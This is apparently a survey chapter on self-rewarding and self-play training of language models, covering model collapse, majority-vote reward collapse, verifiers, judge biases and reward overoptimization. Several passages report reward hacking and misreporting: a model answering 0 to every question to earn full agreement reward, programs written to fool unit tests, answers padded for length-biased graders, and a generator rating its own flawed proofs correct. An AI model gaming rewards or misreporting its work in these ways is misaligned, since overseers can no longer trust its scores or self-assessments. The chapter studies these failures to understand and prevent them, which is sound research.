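Selection only helps if the answers differ in quality, but training on selected answers makes the model's later answers more alike. Song and colleagues tracked this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Over repeated rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$.

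Average accuracy in one attempt can rise while the chance of solving a hard problem in many attempts falls. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of attempts and another in 5%. Training raises the first figure to 95% but lowers the second to 0.5%, because the judge rarely ranks the unusual correct answer above the wrong ones. Average accuracy in one attempt rises from 33% to 48%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 50 attempts falls from 92% to 22%. The next round then has few pairs of right and wrong answers to train on, because nearly all the answers to the first problem are right and nearly all the answers to the second are wrong.

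To find the cause, the team repeated the rounds with the 7-billion-parameter model and two other judges. Pass@k didn't fall when correct answers were used to decide what to keep, but it fell much as before when the 72-billion-parameter model was the judge. The loss therefore came from accepting wrong answers, which then crowded out rare correct ones. Even a judge ten times the size of the generator accepted enough wrong answers to cause this loss.

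### A judge that favours its own style

Self-preference can produce the same narrowing even when no answer is wrong. Suppose two styles of answer are equally good, but the model uses one of them 60% of the time and, as judge, scores that style half a point higher. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal update raises that style's share to 71%, 80% and 87% over three rounds. The average score rises each round, although the answers are no better. Once nearly every answer has that style, the bonus no longer separates one answer from another, and the average score levels off.

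Song and colleagues' judges were also lenient in general. When several models scored their own answers, each gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. So many top scores create ties and let mistakes pass any fixed threshold. The experiments don't separate self-preference from other judging errors, so we don't know how much of the saturation self-preference explains.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that occurs when each new model trains on the unselected output of the previous one. It can happen without a faulty judge. If 1% of a model's answers are of some rare kind, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a model that learned only from that sample would never write one. Zenil and colleagues calculated this drift.

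In self-rewarding training, the judge influences which answers disappear. A good judge removes mostly bad answers, which is why Song and colleagues point to reliable verification as a defence against model collapse, but a judge that mistakes unusual answers for bad ones speeds up the loss of unusual answers. Some researchers also use "model collapse" for the reinforcement learning failures described below, which are caused by the reward rather than the sampling.

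### SPIN's peak at the third round

SPIN reuses its human answers in every round, so it isn't exposed to model collapse in the same way. It can still run out of useful comparisons. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran SPIN for five rounds on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with 50,000 annotated answers. They compared it with their own variant, T-SPIN. These are average scores on ten benchmarks:

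| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN's overall score fell by half a point after the third round, which is small enough to be chance, but the later rounds seem to have improved one ability while weakening another. Between the third and fifth rounds, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 57.7 to 53.6, while its score for following instructions rose from 14.5 to 22.9.

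As the model's answers become more like the human ones, the model learns less from each pair, and it learns nothing from a pair of identical answers. SPIN also scores an answer by how much its probability has risen since the previous round. A human answer can therefore score higher than the model's answer and still be less likely, as it was in nearly half the pairs that Wang, Sun and colleagues examined.

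T-SPIN adds a third answer, $y_0$, which the model wrote before any of this training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y') - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the human answer, $y'$ is the model's answer from the latest round, and $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$. The team set $\alpha$ to 1 and, after the first round, $\beta$ to 0.1. The first term compares the human answer with the latest answer, using their actual probabilities. The second compares the latest answer with the original answer, and these still differ when the latest answer is close to the human one. Without the second term, the average reached 41.79 in round five, so both changes helped.

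T-SPIN was still improving when the experiment ended, though by only 0.24 points a round. The method relies on the model's newer answers being better than its original ones, so if an early round made them worse, later rounds would reinforce the mistake.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning updates a model after every small batch of problems, so it resembles many very short rounds. In the label-free version, the reward comes from the model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each math problem and rewarded the solutions that reached the most common final answer.

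At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training with the correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy peaked at about 75% of the final accuracy from training with correct answers, then fell sharply. The peak came after 400 to 600 steps of 16 problems each, when the model had trained on about half of the dataset.

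The reward kept rising as accuracy fell, because a model can make its answers agree perfectly by giving the same one to every question. In one example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 846 steps on science problems correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned the full reward.

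He et al. compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one based on majority votes and four on the model's confidence. All five helped at first, but performance eventually declined under nearly every combination of settings. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, which strong sharpening can also do. Rewarding low uncertainty per word produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and a milder measure of confidence. Even with the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

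The type of reward also affects how far the damage spreads to other skills. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after they collapsed on mathematics. Confidence-based rewards lowered those scores too. Majority voting barely changed them, apparently because the model had learned to insert a wrong final answer but had kept most of its reasoning.

The starting model matters more than the settings. In He and colleagues' tests, the rewards for Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model, had become almost unrelated to correctness by step 40. For a Qwen model with further training, more than 80% of the rewards were accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers.

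### Why wrong majority votes do little harm at first

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) and He and colleagues both prove that, on a single problem, a majority-vote reward reinforces the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy on new problems still rises at first, even though many of the votes are wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the total to the same parameters. In a typical batch, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does serious harm only if other wrong labels move the parameters in the same direction. When a batch grows from 16 problems to 256, the total effect of errors in the same direction grows 16-fold,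 but unrelated errors partly cancel, so their total effect grows only about fourfold.

To check this, the team measured the cosine between updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine was 0.61 between two updates based on correct answers to different problems, and 0.60 between an update based on majority votes and one based on correct answers. Replacing the answer key with votes therefore changed the direction about as much as choosing different problems did.

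The researchers then deliberately corrupted correct labels, either at random or by a rule that penalized long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones. This table shows the cosine with the correct direction for a smaller Qwen3 model, corrected for sampling noise, which can push an estimate slightly above 1:

| Share of labels changed | At random | By the rule about length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
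| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

This resembles the difference between annotators' random and shared errors, except that here the errors are shared across problems instead of people. Training still moves the model in the right direction on average when 30% of the labels are wrong at random, but it moves the model slightly in the wrong direction when the same number are wrong in a consistent way.

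Even so, training on votes worked less well than training on correct answers. After 20 steps, single-attempt accuracy on 500 competition problems had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts had risen by only 2.6 points with votes, but by 9.9 with correct answers. Training on votes mostly made the model give its usual answer more reliably, while correct answers made that answer right more often. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than they would if they were independent, which could become important over hundreds of steps.

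### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

When He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps, it stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more, even though more training data usually makes a model more robust. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) traces the collapse to the parameters that problems share.

In Ding's simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers. The model gives the first answer to problem $i$ with probability $p_i = \sigma(z_i)$, where

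$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The term $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone. The term $v$ is anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a liking for a particular number, and $\lambda$ is the strength of its effect. If the model samples three answers and rewards the majority, the average push on each problem is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when the first answer is the favourite and negative when it isn't, so the model drifts towards its current favourite on each problem. While $p$ is between 21% and 79%, a small shared shift strengthens the push in the same direction, so the shift grows. It dies away once most problems have settled outside that range.

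With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle, but every problem still contributes to the shared shift. The shift wins if the number of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the random shift that starts the process, $F_0$ is the push at the model's starting confidence, and $F_{\max}$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096. Raising the starting confidence from 60% to 70% makes this critical number about five times larger, and doubling $\lambda$ cuts it to about a quarter. Above 79%, a small shared shift never grows, however many problems there are.

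The theory also accounts for He and colleagues' observation that less certain starting models fail sooner. In a small language model, Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared direction and caused it by putting the direction back. But forecasts of which runs would collapse, based on the model's initial state, were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. Training changes how strongly problems affect one another, but the formula holds this fixed.

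### How much longer the remedies last

Researchers have tried to delay the decline in several ways:

| Change | How long the gains or stability lasted | Information from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the best point (Shafayat and colleagues) | Keeps the peak but adds no further gains | Correct answers to 1% of the problems |
| Votes taken once, from the starting model (Shafayat and colleagues) | Much more stable, with a similar peak | None |
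| Only the easiest third of the problems (Shafayat and colleagues) | No collapse in three passes, or about 1,090 steps | None, if the model's own agreement identifies the easy ones |
| 128 problems or fewer (He and colleagues) | No collapse in 600 steps | None |
| T-SPIN (Wang, Sun and colleagues) | Still rising slowly at round five, where SPIN peaked at three | The same 50,000 annotated answers in every round |
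| Retraining the judge (Chu and colleagues' *J-Zero*) | Ten rounds, where a frozen judge's gains levelled off after three | The researchers' rules for labelling pairs |

Taking the votes only once prevents the model from changing the labels in its own favor, but it also prevents the labels from improving. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the update that correct answers would have given. Very small datasets similarly limit improvement, because the model soon gives the same answer on every attempt at a problem, and the reward then provides no further training signal.

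Choosing easier problems looks like the best option that needs no outside information. Training on them lasted about twice as long as training on the full dataset, and accuracy roughly matched that of training on all the problems with correct answers. This fits Ding's theory, because easy problems are the ones on which the model's answers already agree. The approach depends on skills carrying over from easy problems to hard ones, and the experiment covered only mathematics.

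Other changes have helped less. Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch to 512 problems, but majority voting still did worse than using correct answers. Ding added a reward for keeping the overall mix of answers balanced, which stopped the model from giving the same answer to everything, but another shared shift replaced it and accuracy still fell.

A stronger filter can also increase the gain from each round. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three different judging prompts, the gap for the largest Qwen-2 model rose from 2.5 points with the best single prompt to 3.7. They didn't test whether the larger gap would last for more rounds.

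## Whether lasting gains need a check from outside the model

When a model judged badly in these experiments, the training loop usually had no way to correct the error. Information from outside the model being trained could correct it. Self-play programs for board games had such information in every game and used it to go well past human level.

### Games in which the rules decide who won

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned from databases of games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play instead, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its program, AlphaZero, started with random parameters and was given only the rules of each game.

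AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the game's result, $v$. Before each move, the program uses both to explore possible continuations, spending more of its search on moves that look promising. The share of the search that each move receives, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, is usually a better guide than $\mathbf{p}$ because it takes account of what could happen later. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimizes

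$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to choose the moves the search favoured. The third keeps the parameters $\theta$ small, and $c$ sets how strongly. If the network rates a position at 0.8, the first term is 3.24 when it goes on to lose and 0.04 when it wins.

AlphaZero's estimate $v$ of a position is much like a self-rewarding model's score for an answer. But AlphaZero learns $v$ by predicting the results of games, which the rules determine without error. A win doesn't prove that every move was good, since the opponent may have played worse. The opponent is the same network, though, so a trick that works only against bad play stops working once the network learns to counter it.

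AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training in which 5,000 specialised processors generated games. During training, it rediscovered the 12 most popular human chess openings. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It also won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and lost eight. By contrast, the chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate players rated up to 1500 never surpassed those players.

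### Signals for language models, from strict to loose

Few of the tasks people give language models have rules that decide who won. Kimi, the brand under which the Chinese company Moonshot AI releases its models, gives mathematics and competition programming as typical checkable tasks, and writing a research report as one that is usually considered uncheckable. Between a chess result and a bare opinion there are several kinds of signal:

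| Signal | What it adds to a closed loop | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A reliable test of whether each step follows from the axioms | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Unit tests | What a program does when it runs on chosen inputs | Faults that the tests don't reach, and code written to fool them |
| Known final answer | The correct result for each problem | A correct result from faulty reasoning |
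| Written scoring criteria | Somebody's decision about what a good answer needs | Answers that satisfy the wording but not its purpose, and scoring mistakes |
| The model's opinion | Nothing | Any mistake the model doesn't recognise |

A proof checker adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it carries out long calculations without mistakes, which the model can't do reliably. Unit tests do much the same for programs, but only for the inputs they cover.

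Known final answers can be used to check a model's results, but not its reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that many proofs have no numerical answer to check.

Even when the criteria are written down, a model usually does the scoring. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that model judges are sensitive to the order and presentation of answers, but that rubrics at least make the standard explicit. A rubric that the model writes for itself, as in *EvoLM*, adds no information to the loop, so criteria count as an outside signal only if they come from a source other than the model.

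Tests that occasionally accept wrong answers do more harm when the task is hard. Suppose 20% of a model's programs for some task are correct, and another 1% are wrong but pass the tests. About 95% of the passing programs are then correct, and training on them is safe enough. On a harder task, where only 0.1% are correct and 1% are still wrong but pass, only about 9% of the passing programs are correct. Training on those would mostly teach the model to write wrong programs that pass the tests. A checker that accepts no wrong answers avoids this problem, however rare correct answers are.

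*Reward Engine* tries to prevent these leaks. It tests a scoring procedure against counterexamples before using it, and it accepts a repair only if the procedure still handles all the earlier cases. It freezes the procedure during use so the answers can't influence the scoring.

### A proof judge that starts from human grades

DeepSeek's model DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs in ordinary language, which proof-checking software can't verify. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a judge to grade the proofs, first on human grades and later on the model's own.

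Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from a website for mathematics competitions and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts graded a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Shao and colleagues don't say how many proofs were graded when they describe the data. They trained the judge to list a proof's faults and then give a score $s'$, with a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's grade.

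Under this reward, a judge could earn full marks for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it listed. So experts also graded the judge's written analyses, and the team used those grades to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself. The judge still scored proofs as accurately as before.

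The generator started from the judge's parameters and learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. For output in the right format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof receives up to 0.24 if the generator reports the flaw, and nothing if it rates the proof correct. The team added this incentive because the generator tended to rate its proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws.

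As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find, so the team automated the grading. The judge wrote many independent analyses of each new proof, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a fault. A proof received the lowest score any analysis gave it if the vote upheld enough of the analyses with that score. If the vote upheld no reported fault, the proof received full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automated grades replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

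Repeating the analysis helps because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If a single analysis finds a particular error 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{16}$). Extra analyses can't help with an error that the judge never recognises, just as extra annotators can't correct a misconception that most of them share.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. It used a great deal of computation, starting each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then improving them over as many as 16 rounds. Experts graded the final proofs.

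The model wrote better proofs than any of that year's contestants, after learning to judge partly from its own automated grades. But those grades only had to match the experts' grades, and the published results don't separate the last two rounds from the rounds that used human labels. The experiment is good evidence that a model can take over grading after people have taught it the standard, though it doesn't show that the model's grading became better than theirs.

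### A critic that also learns from checkable tasks

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, applies a similar idea to open-ended work. Moonshot says the model acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, and that training keeps updating the critic with results from tasks that have one.

Moonshot first trained the critic on a mix of public and in-house preference data, but doesn't give the size of that data. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each open-ended prompt, and the critic compared them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria were general, such as clarity and natural conversation. Others prohibited tricks such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer is good. Human annotators wrote further criteria for particular kinds of instruction.

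At the same time, the model worked on mathematics, logic puzzles and programming problems with known answers or tests. Moonshot used the results to keep retraining the critic. This was meant to make the critic's judgments of open-ended work more reliable too, and to keep it up to date as the generator's answers changed.

The resulting model ranked fifth overall on LMArena in July 2025, and first among models with downloadable weights, based on more than 3,000 user votes. In Moonshot's own comparisons on Chinese prompts, it won 65% of the time against the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, lost 17%, and tied the rest. But Moonshot changed many things at once and didn't report results for a version trained without the critic, or with a critic that wasn't trained on checkable tasks, so these results can't show how much the critic or the checkable tasks contributed.

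Moonshot also acknowledges that, because the criteria penalise disclaimers and hedging, the critic may favour confident answers to questions that have no clear answer. Annotators often make the same mistake. Training on checkable tasks seems unlikely to correct it, because hedging rarely earns a reward on a mathematics problem with one right answer.

### Running out of useful tasks

Even a perfect check can't help a model that has nothing left to learn from its tasks. A chess program that trains by playing itself always has a suitable opponent, because the opponent improves along with it. A language model that trains without new human problems has to invent its own and keep them at a useful level of difficulty.

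Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, divide this work into three roles, which one model can fill: a proposer that writes tasks, a solver that attempts them and a verifier that scores the attempts. Among the earlier systems they review, Absolute Zero has the model invent programming tasks and checks the answers by running the code. Its proposer tended to drift towards trivial tasks, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. R-Zero instead takes the solver's majority answer as correct, and its performance peaked early and then declined.

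A common remedy is to reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time, because these give the most contrast between good and bad attempts. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. The variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. Liu and colleagues object that difficulty is a poor guide to how much the solver can learn from a task. A proposer could keep the success rate at 50% with ever longer versions of the same puzzle.

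They measure epiplexity instead, the amount of learnable structure in the data. Using Absolute Zero's setup, they compared three kinds of programming task:

- In deduction, the solver works out a program's output from its input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that would give a certain output.
- In induction, it writes a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs.

Induction tasks contained much more learnable structure than the other tasks, and stronger proposers wrote tasks with more of it. As the solver grew larger, the amount it could learn rose and then fell, perhaps because larger models had enough capacity to memorise the tasks.

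When the team ran self-play over many rounds, the learnable structure fluctuated sharply instead of growing. The solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks became repetitive. Running the code reliably checked every answer, so the quality of the check can't have been the only problem.

Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting progress. The proposer and verifier have to improve whenever the solver does. The model needs more parameters or more time to reason as the tasks become richer. The system also has to look for new outside information that suits its current weaknesses. For example, it could find documents about a subject the solver keeps failing on, then write tasks that require them. A fixed collection of documents wouldn't be enough, because the model would eventually exhaust it. The small experiments support the diagnosis, but they don't test whether meeting all three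 conditions would keep a model improving. Liu and colleagues also say closing the gap between the roles currently works only where answers are easy to check.

Some evidence suggests that a model can generate useful training data without any check on correctness. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write text for a second model, the learner. They rewarded the generator according to how much each training step reduced the learner's loss on a store of earlier training text. Trivial text and random noise both receive almost no reward under this scheme. The learner scored higher on average on GLUE, a set of language tests, than one trained on text from a fixed generator.

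This counts against the strict claim that every gain needs an outside check. But the reward measures structure rather than truth, so a consistent but false account of how a disease spreads could be as easy to learn as a correct one. Su and colleagues tested how well the learner handled other language tasks, but not whether it could judge answers.

### Proofs that no person graded

Mathematics offers a check about as strict as the rules of chess. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes theorem proving as a game. One of his examples is a prize problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Alexeev and Mixon had ChatGPT write the Lean proof for it.

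A much larger example followed on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he presented the complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

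The next day, the communities that develop Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Their joint statement, which appears in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), gives four reasons:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's formal wording of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
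- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including some written in different programming languages.

People still had to specify what the proof had to prove, but nobody had to grade the argument. Lean's kernel provides an independent check because it applies fixed logical rules and doesn't share Claude's tendencies or training, whereas a language model that judges its own answers lacks this independence. A bug in one proof checker is also unlikely to recur in another that someone else wrote in a different language.

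These proofs show that computers can confirm results beyond all earlier human work without a human grader, but they don't show this for matters of preference. Lean can only check exact statements, and nobody can write one for "this is the kinder way to refuse an invitation". The Riemann proof also isn't a test of self-rewarding training, because a mathematician produced it by working with an already trained model.

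### Whether skill carries over to uncheckable work

Strict checks would be useful for far more tasks if practice on mathematics and code also made a model a better judge of essays and advice. Kimi K2's training relies on this transfer, and there is some indirect support for it. *SPARK* reported better judging after training on problems with checkable answers. Su and colleagues cite an experiment in which self-play on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, improved results on reasoning benchmarks by 10%. Those benchmarks also have known answers, so the experiment shows transfer only from one checkable task to another.

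Shao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against transfer. Models trained on final answers became very good at competition problems but often accepted invalid proofs, including some with obvious logical flaws. Judging a proof is about as close to solving a mathematics problem as a task without a checkable answer can be. If skill didn't carry over reliably there, we should expect less of it to carry over to judgments about tone or tact. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to assess its proofs only after experts had graded proofs and analyses directly.

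Two earlier results in the debate suggest that a model's skill at some tasks doesn't always carry over to others. Batjargal's model, which learned to judge code from test results, improved on its training problems but not on new ones. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, general ability didn't consistently predict how well models judged safety. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that even in the strongest current models, the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

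A fair test would start with two copies of one critic, trained on the same human preferences, and update only one of them on checkable tasks. Both would then judge open-ended answers labeled by another source. Moonshot hasn't published such a comparison for Kimi K2.

Transfer is more plausible for some parts of a judgment than for others. The quality of a research report depends partly on whether its figures add up and its sources support its claims, and practice in careful checking could well help a model judge both. Moonshot treated part of this as a separate task and trained a judge to find sentences that state a fact without support in the supplied text. The report's quality also depends on what its readers wanted, including how long they wanted it to be, and a model can't learn that from solved equations.

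## How to measure a model that may be better than its graders

When no program can verify an answer, a person or another model has to grade it. If the grader is no better than the data the model learned from, the score may rise either because the answers improved or because the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Let $b$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, $p$ the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer, and $q$ the chance that the grader rejects a wrong one. The approval rate is then

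$$A = b\,p + (1-b)(1-q)$$

Suppose a model is right half the time, and its graders accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its approval rate is then 65%. If training raises its accuracy to 70%, approval rises to 75%. But approval also reaches 75% if accuracy stays at 50% and the wrong answers become plausible enough for graders to accept 60% of them.

### Longer answers in the self-rewarding experiment

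The second explanation is hard to rule out in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2. While the model's win rate on AlpacaEval doubled, its average answer grew from 1,092 characters after training on human data to 1,552 after one self-rewarding round and 2,552 after two. The main judge was GPT-4, and model judges tend to favour long answers.

Later versions also did better in a blind comparison where three of the researchers who designed the method judged each pair. But the comparison covered only 50 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The graders were also judging their own method, and although they didn't know which model wrote each answer, they could see its length.

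Tests with known answers showed no such improvement:

| Test | After human data | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 85.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

Yuan and colleagues describe these scores as roughly unchanged and note that their training prompts had little to do with such skills. The model may well have become better at conversation while getting slightly worse at science questions, but the evidence for the improvement comes from graders who may simply have liked longer answers. The team acknowledges that length may have contributed, and that relying on language models for both training and evaluation needs closer analysis.

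### Correcting for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit this formula to GPT-4's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the comparison model, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The number $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off, extra length has little further effect once the difference is large. The last term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions over all 805 prompts with the length term set to zero.

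For example, if $\phi$ is 1 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the answer it is compared with, the length term is 0.76. Removing it would lower a 50% chance of winning to about 32%.

The length correction makes the test harder to game by changing answer length. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With the correction, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the test's correlation with rankings from LMArena's human voters from 0.94 to 0.98.

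Some of the gains from self-rewarding remain after this correction. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* includes a run of ordinary self-rewarding in which the team chose training pairs to keep answers from growing longer. The winner was the shortest of the answers with nearly the top score, and the loser was the longest of those near the bottom. Over four rounds, average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the score rose only from 24.2% to 27.3%, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure.

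Whether a round appears to help can also depend on which of the two measures is used. Without the rule about length, the fourth round raised the raw win rate from 34.6% to 36.1%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 34.9% to 34.7%. With a stricter version of the rule, the raw rate fell to 32.0% and the length-controlled rate rose to 35.8%. These differences are small, but developers often choose between model versions based on differences of this size.

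*Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning against a reward model, made a similar correction and found a modest effect. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the models that wrote longer answers by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change their ranking.

Length control can also remove real quality, because a longer answer may be more useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared both measures with people's choices, using answers that GPT-4 wrote under different instructions:

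| Type of answer | People's win rate | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw rate was closer to people's choices in all three cases. People may also like length for its own sake, so this doesn't prove that the raw rate was closer to the truth. The length-controlled rate is best used to check whether length alone could explain a gain.

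Newer judges need less correction. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with harmless text and found that a measure of length bias fell from 0.547 for a small Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. But one of the MiniMax models still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

### The curve of proxy score against true score

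Length is only one feature that a grader can overvalue. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the combined effect of all such features in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders, so that they could know the true score of every answer. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. Then they selected answers that scored well with a proxy, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked the results with the gold model.

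The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is to write $n$ answers and keep the one it scores highest. This moves the output away from the original model by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the second formula is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the proxy's size and how much data it learned from. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, keeping the best of about 150 answers gives the largest true gain, 1.0. Keeping the best of about 22,000 gives only 0.75, although the winning answer has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

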